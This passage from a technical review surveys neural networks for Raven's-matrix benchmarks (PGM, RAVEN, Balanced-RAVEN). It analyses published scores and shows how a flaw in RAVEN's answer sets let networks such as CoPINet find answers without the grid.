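If comparing pairs is WReN's main weakness, comparing three panels at a time should help a great deal. Zheng, Zha and Wei (2019) tried this with the Logic Embedding Network (LEN) in *Abstract Reasoning with Distracting Features*. The eight context panels and one candidate form 84 groups of three. LEN uses one function for the six groups that are rows or columns of the completed grid and a second function for the other 78. Both functions also receive a summary of all eight context panels. As in WReN, the network adds up the results and computes a score for the candidate.

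LEN reached 68.1% in the neutral regime and 82.3% with rule labels. Both scores are only about 5.5 points above WReN's, although LEN has about 5.5 million adjustable weights and WReN has 1.2 million, by Małkiński and Mańdziuk's count. A version of LEN that processes shapes and lines in separate streams reached 70.3% and 84.1%.

Changing the mix of training problems had a larger effect. Zheng and colleagues regarded distractors as the main obstacle and thought that a network would cope better if it trained on the different types of problem in a suitable order. They added a second network, the teacher, which sets the share of each training batch that comes from each type of problem. It uses LEN's recent errors to learn, by trial and error, which mixtures improve LEN's accuracy on problems outside the training set. With the teacher, LEN's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 79.8%, and the two-stream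 version with both teacher and labels reached 88.9%. Six established methods for choosing or weighting training examples all lowered LEN's accuracy, some slightly and others considerably.

The 79.8% result still relies on information about the rules, though less directly than auxiliary training does, because the teacher sorts the training problems by the rules they contain.

In *Abstract Diagrammatic Reasoning with Multiplex Graph Networks*, Wang, Jamnik and Lio (2020) introduced MXGNet, a network that compares parts of panels instead of whole panels. To establish which panels belong together, a preliminary network learns a weight for each of many groups of three neighbouring panels. After ten passes through the data, the three rows and three columns had weights between 0.81 and 0.90, and no other group exceeded 0.41. The network had thus learned from the data that rules run along rows and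 columns, an assumption that LEN's designers had built in.

MXGNet then builds a graph for each row and column. The nodes are parts of the three panels, such as individual shapes, and the connections link parts of different panels. On PGM, each connection carries six lists of numbers, so that one can describe, say, a difference in size and another a difference in colour. The network combines these lists at the nodes of the third panel by taking the maximum, minimum, sum and mean over the connections. The sum helps count shapes, and the maximum can show whether any shape matches. A final network compares the results for the complete rows and columns with those for the row and column that contain the candidate.

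MXGNet scored 66.7% in the neutral regime when trained on answers alone, slightly less than LEN. With rule labels it reached 89.6%, 12.7 points more than WReN. When Wang and colleagues removed the graphs, it still scored 83.2%, which kept about half of that advantage. They suggest that comparing only rows and columns made learning more efficient. With graphs that carry only one list per connection, it scored 88.3%.

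### Several layers and better training

Jahrens and Martinetz kept the comparison of pairs but repeated it. In a standard relation network, the results for all pairs end up in one sum. In their Multi-Layer Relation Network (MLRN), the first layer computes a separate sum for each panel:

*x*ᵢ′ = Σⱼ *g*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

This produces nine new embeddings, each describing a panel and its relations to the other eight. The next layer compares the new embeddings in pairs, using its own *g*. Only the last layer adds everything together and passes the total to *f*. For an XOR problem, the first layer can combine the first two panels of a row in the embedding of the second panel. When the next layer compares that embedding with the third panel, the input to a single application of *g* includes information from the whole row.

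Their second change, magnitude encoding, concerns the shades of grey. A network normally receives the brightness of each pixel as one number. Jahrens and Martinetz suspected that this information faded inside the network before the panels could be compared, so they replaced the number with 20 numbers, each of which responds most strongly to a different brightness. For a pixel of brightness *x*, on a scale from −1 to 1, the entry that belongs to brightness *c* has the value

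exp(−(*x* − *c*)² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.28

With five entries instead of 20, the values of *c* would be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a pixel of brightness 0.5 would become approximately (0, 0, 0.2, 1, 0.2).

Barrett and colleagues had trained their network with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to keep it from memorising examples. Jahrens and Martinetz instead used L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. In some experiments they also replaced Adam, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, with LAMB, which scales the adjustments to the size of the weights in each layer. They measured the effects of these changes in the neutral regime, without rule labels. The last two columns refer to problems with a single rule.

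| Network | Magnitude encoding | Procedure | All problems | XOR | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WReN with dropout | No | Adam | 62.6% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 1 layer, L2 | No | Adam | 82.3% | 69.2% | 72.0% |
| 3 layers, L2 | No | Adam | 84.3% | 78.1% | 71.8% |
| 3 layers, L2 | Yes | Adam | 96.4% | 89.6% | 93.8% |
| 1 layer, L2 | No | LAMB | 94.1% | 81.5% | 91.8% |
| 3 layers, L2 | No | LAMB | 88.6% | 89.0% | 73.6% |
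| 3 layers, L2 | Yes | LAMB | 98.0% | 93.9% | 96.7% |

The full network reached 98.0%. Replacing dropout with L2 regularisation alone raised the single-layer WReN from 62.6% to 82.3%, and adding LAMB raised the same design to 94.1%. A single layer of pairwise panel comparisons can therefore solve almost all of the neutral regime, and the original 62.6% was mostly due to how Barrett and colleagues trained the network.

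Without rule labels, VAE-WReN, LEN and MXGNet scored between 1.6 and 5.5 points higher than the baseline network, but a different form of regularisation could have raised the baseline's own score by 20 points. The three designs might also have scored much higher with better training, so the published figures do not show which one is best.

The additional layers helped with XOR, as expected from the analysis of pairs. In the single-layer network trained with LAMB, accuracy was 81.5% on XOR and above 95% on every other relation. Three layers with magnitude encoding raised XOR accuracy to 93.9%. The benefit of magnitude encoding is less clear. Three-layer networks without it remained poor at colour under either training procedure, but a single-layer network trained with LAMB reached 91.8% on colour without it and did slightly worse with it.

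Jahrens and Martinetz trained the three-layer network several times with identical settings, and about half of the runs with magnitude encoding performed no better than a network without it. Each run took about 27 hours on four graphics cards.

MRNet, which Benny, Pekar and Wolf published in 2021, returned to groups of three panels. As Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe it, the network computes embeddings of every panel at three resolutions, so that some preserve fine detail and others summarise larger areas. A separate relation network processes each resolution and considers only the rows and columns. MRNet scored 93.4% in the neutral regime without rule labels. It has 19.5 million weights, many more than WReN.

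### Beyond the neutral regime

Test scores outside the neutral regime are available for only some of these networks. All scores in the table below come from training on answers alone, except those in the column for MXGNet with labels. A dash means no score is available.

| Regime | WReN | VAE-WReN | MXGNet | MXGNet with labels | MLRN | MRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6% | 64.2% | 66.7% | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.4% |
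| Interpolation | 64.4% | – | 65.4% | 84.6% | 57.8% | 68.1% |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 41.9% | 43.6% | 43.3% | 64.2% | – | 55.3% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2% | 36.8% | 33.6% | 69.3% | – | 38.4% |
| Held-out triples | 19.0% | 24.6% | 19.9% | 20.2% | – | 25.9% |
| Extrapolation | 17.2% | – | 18.9% | 18.4% | 14.9% | 19.2% |
| Held-out line-type | 14.4% | – | 16.7% | 16.8% | – | 30.1% |
| Held-out shape-colour | 12.5% | – | 16.6% | 15.6% | – | 16.9% |

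MLRN has the highest score in the neutral regime and the lowest on both interpolation and extrapolation. Its 14.9% on extrapolation is less than a percentage point above the context-blind ResNet's 14.1%. A network can thus apply the rules almost without error to familiar sizes and shades but do hardly better than guessing when the same rules apply to unfamiliar ones. Magnitude encoding may have made this worse, because it represents different shades with different input numbers, and some of the numbers used for the test shades would seldom have been active in training. Jahrens and Martinetz chose their settings for the neutral regime and left open whether settings chosen for the other regimes would do better.

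Rule labels affected MXGNet much as they had WReN, sharply raising its scores on the two regimes with new combinations but hardly changing them on held-out triples, extrapolation and the two held-out attributes. The exception was interpolation, where labels added 19 points for MXGNet but only 3 for WReN. On held-out line-type, MRNet scored well above the other networks but still solved only 30.1% of the problems.

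Małkiński and Mańdziuk write in their survey that MLRN did worse than VAE-WReN outside the neutral regime, and they suspect overfitting, which means that a network has adapted too closely to its training data. Their table does not support this comparison, because the neutral regime is the only one with results for both models. The other results are on held-out triples and the two kinds of held-out pairs for VAE-WReN, and on interpolation and extrapolation for MLRN. The comparison with WReN is better evidence of overfitting, since MLRN beat WReN by 35 points in the neutral regime but trailed it in interpolation and extrapolation.

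Such gaps are common in the literature on PGM. Of the 32 combinations of network and training method in the survey's table, 15 have a score for the neutral regime only, and nine have scores for all eight. Among those nine, MXGNet with rule labels had the highest average, at 47.3%, compared with 43.4% for MRNet and 32.4% for WReN trained on answers alone.

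## The RAVEN dataset and the first scores above human level, 2019

Barrett and colleagues published no human score for PGM, and all their puzzles shared one panel design, with shapes on a small grid in front of background lines. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced RAVEN, a much smaller and more varied dataset with a human score. They argue that PGM's "gigantic size and limited diversity" could make a close fit to the data look like reasoning ability. A network beat RAVEN's human score before the end of 2019.

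### Puzzles from an image grammar

RAVEN's generator describes every panel with an image grammar, which divides a picture into parts and the parts into objects, much as English grammar divides a sentence into phrases and words. RAVEN's grammar has five levels.

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The whole panel | One panel |
| Structure | How the panel divides into parts | Left and right halves |
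| Component | One of these parts | The left half |
| Layout | How many objects the part holds, and where | One object in the centre |
| Entity | A single object | A large grey square |

Number and position are attributes of a layout, while type, size and colour are attributes of an object.

Different combinations of these elements give seven figure configurations, with 10,000 problems each. Three have a single component: one object in the middle (Center), up to four objects on a 2×2 grid (2x2Grid), or up to nine on a 3×3 grid (3x3Grid). Four have two components: two objects side by side (Left-Right), one object above another (Up-Down), one object inside another (Out-InCenter), or a 2×2 grid of objects inside a larger object (Out-InGrid).

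Each attribute follows one of four rules, which always apply along the rows. Constant, progression and "distribute three" (a distribution of three values) come from Carpenter and colleagues' list. In the fourth, arithmetic, the third panel's value is the sum or difference of the first two. A progression can rise or fall in steps of one or two, so the four rules have eight versions. Zhang and colleagues treat a distribution of two values as a distribution of three in which one value is "nothing".

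All objects in a component follow the same rules, but each component has its own set. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2020), in *Multi-Label Contrastive Learning for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, work through a Left-Right problem with these rules:

| Attribute | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| Number and position | Constant | Constant |
| Type | Constant | Progression |
| Size | Arithmetic (addition) | Arithmetic (addition) |
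| Colour | Arithmetic (addition) | Arithmetic (addition) |

To build a problem, the program first picks the rules and removes everything from the grammar that conflicts with them. For example, if each panel on a 2×2 grid must have one more object than the last, the row has to start with one or two objects. The program then picks a structure and starting values, computes a row, and repeats this until it has three rows. It may add distractors by rotating objects at random or letting the objects within a grid differ from one another.

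RAVEN's program makes each wrong answer by changing a single rule-governed attribute of the correct panel, much as Wang and Su's program did. If the correct panel shows a large black pentagon, the others might show a large grey pentagon, a small black pentagon or a large black square. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because it saves computation and requires a solver to notice small differences.

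### RAVEN and PGM compared

| | PGM | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1.42 million per regime | 70,000 |
| Training problems | 1.2 million per regime | 42,000 |
| Average number of rules per problem | 1.37 | 6.29 |
| Versions of rules | 5 | 8 |
| Figure configurations | 3 | 7 |
| Descriptions of panel structure | None | One for each of 1.12 million panels |

The remaining 28,000 RAVEN problems form validation and test sets of equal size.

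The two averages for the number of rules are not directly comparable, because RAVEN's counts a constant attribute as a rule and PGM has no such rule. Number and position share one rule in RAVEN's count, so a problem has four rules if it has one component and eight if it has two. Over the seven configurations, the average is (3 × 4 + 4 × 8) / 7 = 6.29. Małkiński and Mańdziuk give one worked example for each configuration, and these seven examples contain 27 non-constant rules, just under four per problem. The sample is small, but it suggests that RAVEN problems have almost three times as many rules as PGM problems even without the constant ones.

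Małkiński and Mańdziuk argue that PGM remains the better dataset for testing generalisation because it defines separate regimes for this purpose. RAVEN's standard test set has the same mix of configurations and rules as its training set.

### The human score and the symbolic solver

Zhang and colleagues recruited college students from a psychology department's subject pool. The students first practised on problems from one configuration with only one non-constant rule. They then attempted problems from all seven configurations with complex combinations of rules, and answered 84.4% correctly.

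The researchers gave the students only "easily perceptible" examples, in case some had impaired perception, but the networks' test set also contained problems in which the differences are hard to see. The sample of students may also have been small. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many took part, but the scores for the seven configurations are all multiples of 1/44, apart from rounding, which would fit 44 answers per configuration. The margin of error would then be about 11 percentage points for a single configuration and about 4 for the overall score.

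The students scored 86.4% on Left-Right and 81.8% on Up-Down, a difference that Zhang and colleagues relate to the trouble people have with upside-down faces. If there were 44 answers for each configuration, the difference is only two answers, and some of the finer comparisons like this one would have little support.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote a conventional program that solves the puzzles without training. It uses a symbolic description of every panel and a list of the possible rules. For each candidate answer, it counts how many rules the completed matrix satisfies, then picks the candidate with the highest count. The program solved 100% of the problems, which confirms that every problem has exactly one answer that satisfies all the rules. This result also shows that the reasoning is easy for a program that already has the attributes and the list of rules.

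### The first networks and the Dynamic Residual Tree

The group trained four networks on RAVEN: an LSTM, WReN, a convolutional network (CNN) like Hoshen and Werman's, and ResNet-18, a shallower, 18-layer version of the ResNet-50 that Barrett and colleagues used. The last column in the table below shows ResNet-18 with an added module, the Dynamic Residual Tree (DRT).

| Configuration | People | LSTM | WReN | CNN | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with DRT |
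|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84.4% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 37.0% | 53.4% | 59.6% |
| Center | 95.5% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 33.6% | 52.8% | 58.1% |
| 2x2Grid | 81.8% | 14.1% | 28.6% | 30.3% | 41.9% | 46.5% |
| 3x3Grid | 79.5% | 13.7% | 28.3% | 33.5% | 44.3% | 50.4% |
| Left-Right | 86.4% | 12.8% | 7.5% | 39.4% | 58.8% | 65.8% |
| Up-Down | 81.8% | 12.4% | 6.3% | 41.3% | 60.2% | 67.1% |
| Out-InCenter | 86.4% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 43.2% | 63.2% | 69.1% |
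| Out-InGrid | 81.8% | 13.0% | 10.6% | 37.5% | 53.1% | 60.1% |

People did best on Center, which has only one object per panel. The CNN and ResNet-18 scored lower on it than on all four configurations with two components. The networks also ranked differently than on PGM, where WReN had beaten the convolutional networks.

DRT makes use of the structure descriptions that come with the dataset. For each panel, it builds a small network in the shape of the panel's grammar tree. The panel's embedding enters at the bottom, and each node computes

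*I* = ReLU( *f*( [Σ *I*_c, *w*] ) )

Here *I*_c is the lists of numbers from the nodes directly below, and *w* is a fixed list of 300 numbers that represents the node's label, such as "left". The function *f* is a single fully connected layer, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. DRT adds the result at the top of the tree to the original embedding, so it only has to learn a correction.

The module raised ResNet-18 by 6.1 points and the CNN by 2.4, but the LSTM and WReN by less than one. It uses the annotated structure of each panel, even at test time, while the plain networks must extract that information from the image. The gain is also small compared with the difference between two groups' versions of the same network. The survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk lists a later ResNet-18 without DRT at 77.2%. *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues,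 2020) reports 40.3% without DRT and 40.4% with it on a version of RAVEN with corrected answer sets.

### Why WReN failed

WReN's accuracy was 62.6% on PGM but only 14.7% on RAVEN. On RAVEN, it did well above chance on the two grid configurations, which resemble most PGM panels, and below chance on the configurations with two components. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that the gap arises because WReN is biased towards grids and reasons poorly about independent parts.

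This explanation doesn't account for Center, where there is only one part to reason about and WReN still scored 13.1%. Each configuration has about 2,000 test problems, so random guessing would nearly always score within 1.5 points of 12.5%. A score of 6.3% is too low to be explained by guessing, so the network must have learned a preference that led it away from the correct answer, possibly one that worked on the grids.

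Later that year the same group, joined by the psychologist Hongjing Lu, tested WReN again in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019). They ran it with and without the labels that mark each panel's position, and with and without auxiliary training on the rules.

| | Answers only | With rule labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without position labels | 15.1% | 17.6% |
| With position labels | 17.9% | 34.0% |

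The 15.1% in the first row is close to the original result, both overall and in most individual configurations, so the original network may have lacked position labels. But adding these labels alone raised accuracy by less than three points.

A shortage of training data is another possible cause, since RAVEN has only 3.5% as many training problems as a PGM regime. ARNe, which adds Transformer layers to WReN's design, scored 19.7% when Hahne and colleagues used 10,000 problems per configuration and 92.2% when they used 50,000.

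### Rule labels and transfer between configurations

Auxiliary training had raised WReN's accuracy on PGM by 14 points. When Zhang and colleagues first tried it on RAVEN with rule labels, WReN did not improve and ResNet-18 with DRT fell from 59.6% to 20.7%. With labels for the structure of the panels, ResNet-18 with DRT fell only to 56.9%, and WReN fell to 12.6%. According to the survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, several later groups also found that rule labels reduced accuracy on RAVEN or its successors.

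Małkiński and Mańdziuk blame the format of the labels. Each RAVEN label has nine yes-or-no values, one for each of the four rules and five attributes. Like PGM's labels, they do not show which rule belongs to which attribute, but this matters less in PGM because most of its problems have only one rule. In RAVEN, every attribute follows some rule, so the values for type, size and colour are positive in every problem and give the network no information.

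Labels with so little information would explain why accuracy did not rise, but not why it fell by 39 points. In the second set of runs, the same kind of label nearly doubled WReN's accuracy, but only when the panels had position labels. Małkiński and Mańdziuk later obtained consistent gains with a code that gives each combination of rule and attribute its own value.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ResNet-18 with DRT could apply what it learned on one configuration to another. The last column shows the accuracy of a network trained on the tested configuration itself, if they measured it.

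| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Trained on the tested configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | Left-Right | 40.0% | 41.1% |
| Center | Up-Down | 35.5% | 43.6% |
| Center | Out-InCenter | 38.8% | – |
| Up-Down | Left-Right | 39.5% | 41.1% |
| Left-Right | Up-Down | 38.1% | 43.6% |
| 3x3Grid | 2x2Grid | 39.1% | 40.9% |
| 2x2Grid | 3x3Grid | 38.7% | 43.7% |

Accuracy fell by one to eight points when the configuration changed. The group sees signs of a weak ability to combine rules, because a network trained only on single objects could solve some problems with two. Some of the transfer could have a simpler cause. RAVEN's answer panels contain clues that a context-blind model can use, and the program generates wrong answers the same way for every configuration.

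All these scores are well below those of the network trained on the whole dataset, which reached 65.8% on Left-Right. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the full training set. But the full set also has seven times as many problems as a single configuration, and they did not test the effects of variety and size separately.

### CoPINet

Psychologists have found that people learn a new concept more easily by comparing examples that fit it with examples that do not. This finding led Zhang and colleagues to build the Contrastive Perceptual Inference network (CoPINet), which compares the candidate answers with one another.

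CoPINet completes the matrix with each of the eight answers in turn and computes a set of features for each completed matrix. Its contrast module then subtracts what the eight have in common:

Contrast(*F*ₐ) = *F*ₐ − *h*( Σ *F*_b )

*F*ₐ stands for the features of the matrix completed with answer *a*, and the sum runs over all eight answers. The function *h* is a small convolutional layer trained to summarise the total. If *h* divided by eight, the module would subtract the average features of the eight completed matrices. The result describes how each answer differs from the others. CoPINet repeats this step several times, with further layers in between, before it computes a score for each answer.

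The training objective also changed. A softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so a wrong answer can keep a high score as long as the correct one scores higher. CoPINet instead compares each score with a fixed baseline *b* and maximises

log σ(*s*₊ − *b*) + Σ log(1 − σ(*s*ⱼ − *b*))

where *s*₊ is the score of the correct answer and the sum runs over the seven wrong ones. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training therefore pushes the correct answer above the baseline and every wrong answer below it.

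A third part, the inference branch, receives only the eight context panels. For each attribute, it estimates which of several possible rules applies and passes the estimate to the contrast modules. The branch has no rule labels to learn from, so its "rules" are categories learned in training and may not match the four in the dataset.

CoPINet scored 91.4% on RAVEN, seven points more than the students. Zhang and colleagues wrote that it surpassed human performance on the dataset, but called the comparison "inherently unfair" because the students had no comparable training. The result shaped how others described the field. In 2020, for example, Małkiński and Mańdziuk wrote that deep learning had surpassed human performance on Raven's matrices.

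CoPINet's lead over people came entirely from the configurations with two components, where it scored between 91.4% and 99.7%. On the three with a single component, people were ahead by 4.4 points on 2x2Grid and by less than one on the other two. Problems with two components have the most rules to keep track of, and Carpenter and colleagues had traced much of people's difficulty with Raven's test to the limits of working memory. CoPINet's advantage may therefore be weak evidence of its ability to find rules.

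Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a broader objection to such comparisons. The test is meant to measure a general ability, but networks that do well on it after extensive training can't apply what they have learned to any other task.

Zhang and colleagues removed the parts of CoPINet one after another to see what each contributed. The "all parts" row is the complete network, and each row below it lacks one more part.

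| Version | RAVEN | PGM, neutral regime |
|---|---|---|
| All parts | 91.4% | 56.4% |
| Without the inference branch | 90.0% | 54.2% |
| Also with an ordinary softmax objective | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Also without the contrast module | 20.8% | 42.1% |

On PGM, CoPINet did worse than the original WReN. Zhang and colleagues instead compared it with a WReN without position labels, which scored 49.1% even with rule labels. They argue that position labels are a shortcut because swapping the rows or columns of a matrix should not affect how one solves it. This holds for rows, but swapping columns can turn the progression 1, 2, 3 into 2, 1, 3. Hu and colleagues say that earlier networks, including CoPINet, partly ignore properties such as the order of panels within a row. CoPINet also receives some information about position because it sums the features of each row and each column.

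Removing CoPINet's contrast module lowered its accuracy on RAVEN by 65 points, which Zhang and colleagues took as evidence that contrast is crucial to reasoning. On PGM, removing the module lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The difference is probably related to RAVEN's answer panels, which reveal so much that CoPINet reached 94.2% without the grid when Hu and colleagues tested it.

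## The flaw in RAVEN's answer sets and the balanced version, 2020

In 2020 Hu and colleagues showed that a solver can find the correct answer to most RAVEN problems by looking only at the eight answer panels, because of the way RAVEN's program makes wrong answers. They published a corrected dataset, Balanced-RAVEN, which many later papers call I-RAVEN. CoPINet scored 91.4% on RAVEN but 46.1% on Balanced-RAVEN.

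### Finding the answer without the grid

Because each wrong answer in RAVEN differs from the correct panel in only one attribute, the correct values usually outnumber all the others.

Suppose each panel contains one object and the correct answer is a large black pentagon. Two of the wrong answers change its type, two change its size and three change its colour.

| Answer | Type | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
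| A | Pentagon | Large | Light grey |
| B | Triangle | Large | Black |
| C | Pentagon | Small | Black |
| D | Pentagon | Large | White |
| E | Pentagon | Large | Black |
| F | Square | Large | Black |
| G | Pentagon | Medium | Black |
| H | Pentagon | Large | Dark grey |

Six of the objects are pentagons, six are large and five are black. No other value appears more than once. Only the correct answer, E, combines these three values.

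This works for nearly every answer set of this kind. If *n* wrong answers change a particular attribute, its correct value appears 8 − *n* times. Each changed value appears only once, because two answers with the same change would be identical. The correct value is therefore the most common one unless all seven wrong answers change the same attribute.

The clue is stronger when there are more attributes to change. A Center problem has three (type, size and colour), so the correct value of each appears in 5.7 of the eight answer panels on average. A Left-Right problem has six, three for each object, and the average is 6.8. This may be why CoPINet did better on Left-Right (99.1%) than on Center (95.1%), and why its lead over people came entirely from problems with two components. Its scores were lowest on 2x2Grid and 3x3Grid, where the objects within a panel can differ and the values are harder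 to count.

### The repair

Balanced-RAVEN keeps RAVEN's grids and changes only the answer sets. In their survey, Małkiński and Mańdziuk call the new procedure an "iterative tree-based method". A simple tree illustrates the principle, although Hu and colleagues' procedure may differ in detail.

The tree starts with the correct panel, the large black pentagon. The first step adds a copy with a different type, a large black triangle. The second step copies both panels and makes the copies small, which gives four panels. The third step copies all four and makes the copies grey. The eight answers are all the combinations of pentagon or triangle, large or small, and black or grey.

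| Attribute | Original answer set | Balanced answer set |
|---|---|---|
| Type | 6 pentagons, 1 triangle, 1 square | 4 pentagons, 4 triangles |
| Size | 6 large, 1 medium, 1 small | 4 large, 4 small |
| Colour | 5 black, 3 other shades once each | 4 black, 4 grey |

Each value appears as often as its alternative. Every panel also differs from three others in one attribute, from three in two attributes and from one in all three. Comparing the panels therefore doesn't reveal which one the tree started from.

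Balanced answer sets also help a solver that uses the grid but finds only some of the rules. Suppose the solver can narrow the answer to the pentagons and then guesses among them. It has a 17% chance of being right with the original set, which contains six pentagons, and a 25% chance with the balanced set, which contains four. If it can also rule out the pentagons that aren't large, its chances rise to 25% and 50%. A network that scores 46% on Balanced-RAVEN may therefore find every rule in fewer than 46% of the problems.

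### Tests with the grid masked

In *The Scattering Compositional Learner*, Wu, Grosse and colleagues (2020) masked all eight context panels in the original RAVEN problems to find out which networks relied on the shortcut. CoPINet scored 95.0% without the panels, compared with 91.4% with them. Their own small network, the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), scored 12.2% without the panels and 91.6% with them.

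Hu and colleagues' tests gave similar results. A context-blind CoPINet scored 94.2% on RAVEN but 14.2% on Balanced-RAVEN, and a context-blind ResNet fell from 71.9% to chance level. Małkiński and Mańdziuk, who list these results in their survey, also give 94.2% for a context-blind SCL on RAVEN. That figure contradicts the 12.2% that Wu and colleagues measured and was probably copied by mistake from the CoPINet row.

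CoPINet's blind score of 14.2% on Balanced-RAVEN is slightly higher than random guessing would usually produce. With 14,000 test problems, a guesser would score within about 0.6 points of 12.5% in 19 out of 20 attempts. The balanced answer sets may therefore still contain a slight clue, though Małkiński and Mańdziuk regard the blind scores as equivalent to random guessing. Any such clue would be far too weak to explain the scores that networks get with the grid.

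A network can exploit the shortcut only if it can compare the answers with one another. Zhang and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 could do this because it received all the answers in one pass. CoPINet's contrast module made the comparison easier by subtracting what the eight answers have in common.

Suppose the features in this module recorded each object's type, with 1 for the type that is present and 0 for the others, and the module subtracted the average over all eight answers. In the original answer set above, the average is 0.75 for pentagon and 0.125 each for triangle and square. Subtracting it leaves the correct panel with 0.25 for pentagon and −0.125 for each of the other types, and the triangle panel with −0.75 for pentagon and 0.875 for triangle. Across all three attributes, every wrong answer has one large remainder of this kind and the correct answer has none, so the later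 layers would only have to find the answer with the smallest remainders. This would explain why removing the contrast module lowered CoPINet's score by 65 points on RAVEN but only 9 on PGM.

SCL completes the grid with one candidate at a time and scores each result separately, so when the grid is masked, it cannot compare the candidate with anything. WReN also scores candidates separately, and it did little better than chance on RAVEN. But this explanation does not account for LEN, which also scores candidates separately in its published design and whose accuracy fell by more than 30 points on Balanced-RAVEN.

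### Scores before and after the repair

Most of the published scores in the table come from the survey. The last column comes from *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2024), which trained 13 networks under the same set-up, without tuning it for each one, and averaged three runs. Two of the networks have not been introduced yet. Rel-Base combines the embeddings of a completed grid with a simple convolution, and NCD (Noisy Contrast and Decentralization) is trained without the correct answers. A dash means no score is available.

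| Network | RAVEN | Balanced-RAVEN | Change in points | Balanced-RAVEN, common set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | 91.4% | 46.1% | −45.3 | 43.2% |
| LEN | 72.9% | 41.4% | −31.5 | – |
| ResNet-18 with DRT | 59.6% | 40.4% | −19.2 | – |
| ResNet-18 | 53.4% | 40.3% | −13.1 | – |
| Rel-Base | 91.7% | 91.1% | −0.6 | 89.6% |
| SCL | 91.6% | 95.0% | +3.4 | 83.4% |
| LSTM | 13.1% | 18.9% | +5.8 | 27.5% |
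| WReN | 14.7% | 23.8% | +9.1 | 18.4% |
| NCD | 37.0% | 48.2% | +11.2 | – |

CoPINet's drop is well established. Wu and colleagues measured 46.3% on Balanced-RAVEN, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk measured 44.8% in 2020, so four sets of runs are within about three points of one another. Wu and colleagues also reproduced LEN's drop, measuring 39.0%.

A high score on the original RAVEN does not by itself show that a network uses the shortcut. Rel-Base and CoPINet had almost the same accuracy there, but only Rel-Base kept nearly all of it on the balanced version. Scores are harder to interpret for networks with results only on RAVEN. One of them, DCNet, reached 93.6% with a contrast module similar to CoPINet's, so its score may depend heavily on the answer panels.

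The smaller changes in the table are less certain because results for the same network vary considerably between groups. Wu and colleagues trained SCL five times and reported 95.0%, the accuracy of the run with the best validation score. The two later averages are 82.8% and 83.4%. If these are closer to what SCL usually achieves, its accuracy did not rise after the repair. Even 83% is still far above what CoPINet reached on the same problems.

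Networks that find only some of the rules should score somewhat higher on balanced sets, which let them rule out more answers. WReN's scores on the individual configurations suggest that something else also lowered its results on RAVEN. On the four configurations with two components, it scored between 6.3% and 10.6% on RAVEN, which is worse than guessing, and between 21.4% and 22.5% on Balanced-RAVEN.

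A network could score this low through a crude preference, such as always favoring the panel with the largest left object. In a RAVEN problem with six attributes, usually only one of the seven wrong answers changes that object's size. The network picks that answer if the object is larger and guesses among the other seven panels if it is smaller. When both cases are equally likely, its accuracy is ½ × 1/7, or 7.1%, close to WReN's 7.5% on Left-Right. In a balanced set, four panels share the larger size, so the same preference gives ½ × ¼, exactly the chance level of 12.5%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the preference should lower accuracy even more on Center, where WReN scored 13.1% on RAVEN.

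The repair also changes how to interpret the transfer experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which ResNet-18 with DRT trained on a single RAVEN configuration and still scored at least 35% on others. When Wu and colleagues later trained ResNet-18 on single configurations of Balanced-RAVEN, it averaged only 14.5%, with 20.8% on Center and 13.2% on Left-Right. They did not use DRT, but DRT had added only 0.1 points on the balanced dataset when the network trained on all configurations together. Without the shortcut, ResNet-18 learned very little from a single configuration, so most of what transferred between configurations in the earlier experiment was probably the shortcut.

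### SRAN

Hu and colleagues built the Stratified Rule-Aware Network (SRAN) alongside the new dataset. SRAN reached 60.8% on Balanced-RAVEN, about 15 points more than CoPINet. They based its design on the observation that solving a matrix involves finding a rule in one row or column and checking that it holds in another.

SRAN examines the matrix at three levels: single panels, single rows or columns, and pairs of rows or columns. For a pair of rows, it stacks all six panels into one input for a separate convolutional network. After each level, a small MLP merges the new information with that from the previous level. Małkiński and Mańdziuk explain that this produces an embedding for each pair of rows. The first two rows form the reference pair because both are complete. Each of the other pairs combines one of these rows with the third row, completed with a candidate answer.

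Training makes the reference more similar to pairs that contain the correct answer and less similar to pairs that contain a wrong one. SRAN therefore learns to recognise whether the completed third row follows the same rules as the rows above it. It can also compare columns in the same way.

SRAN's scores ranged from 42.4% on the 3x3Grid configuration to 78.2% on Center. In PGM's neutral regime it scored 71.3%, compared with 56.4% for CoPINet. SRAN has 44 million adjustable weights, about 320 times as many as SCL, and is the largest of the networks whose sizes Małkiński and Mańdziuk compared.

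Some papers give a different figure for Hu and colleagues' network. Wu and colleagues list 63.9% for HriNet, which Hu's group described in 2020 in *Hierarchical Rule Induction Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*. HriNet appears to be an earlier version of SRAN. Its accuracy seems to depend on its size. When Małkiński and Mańdziuk replaced its three ResNets with smaller image networks to save time and memory, it scored 50.6%. When they later ran SRAN itself, it scored 58.2%, close to the published 60.8%.

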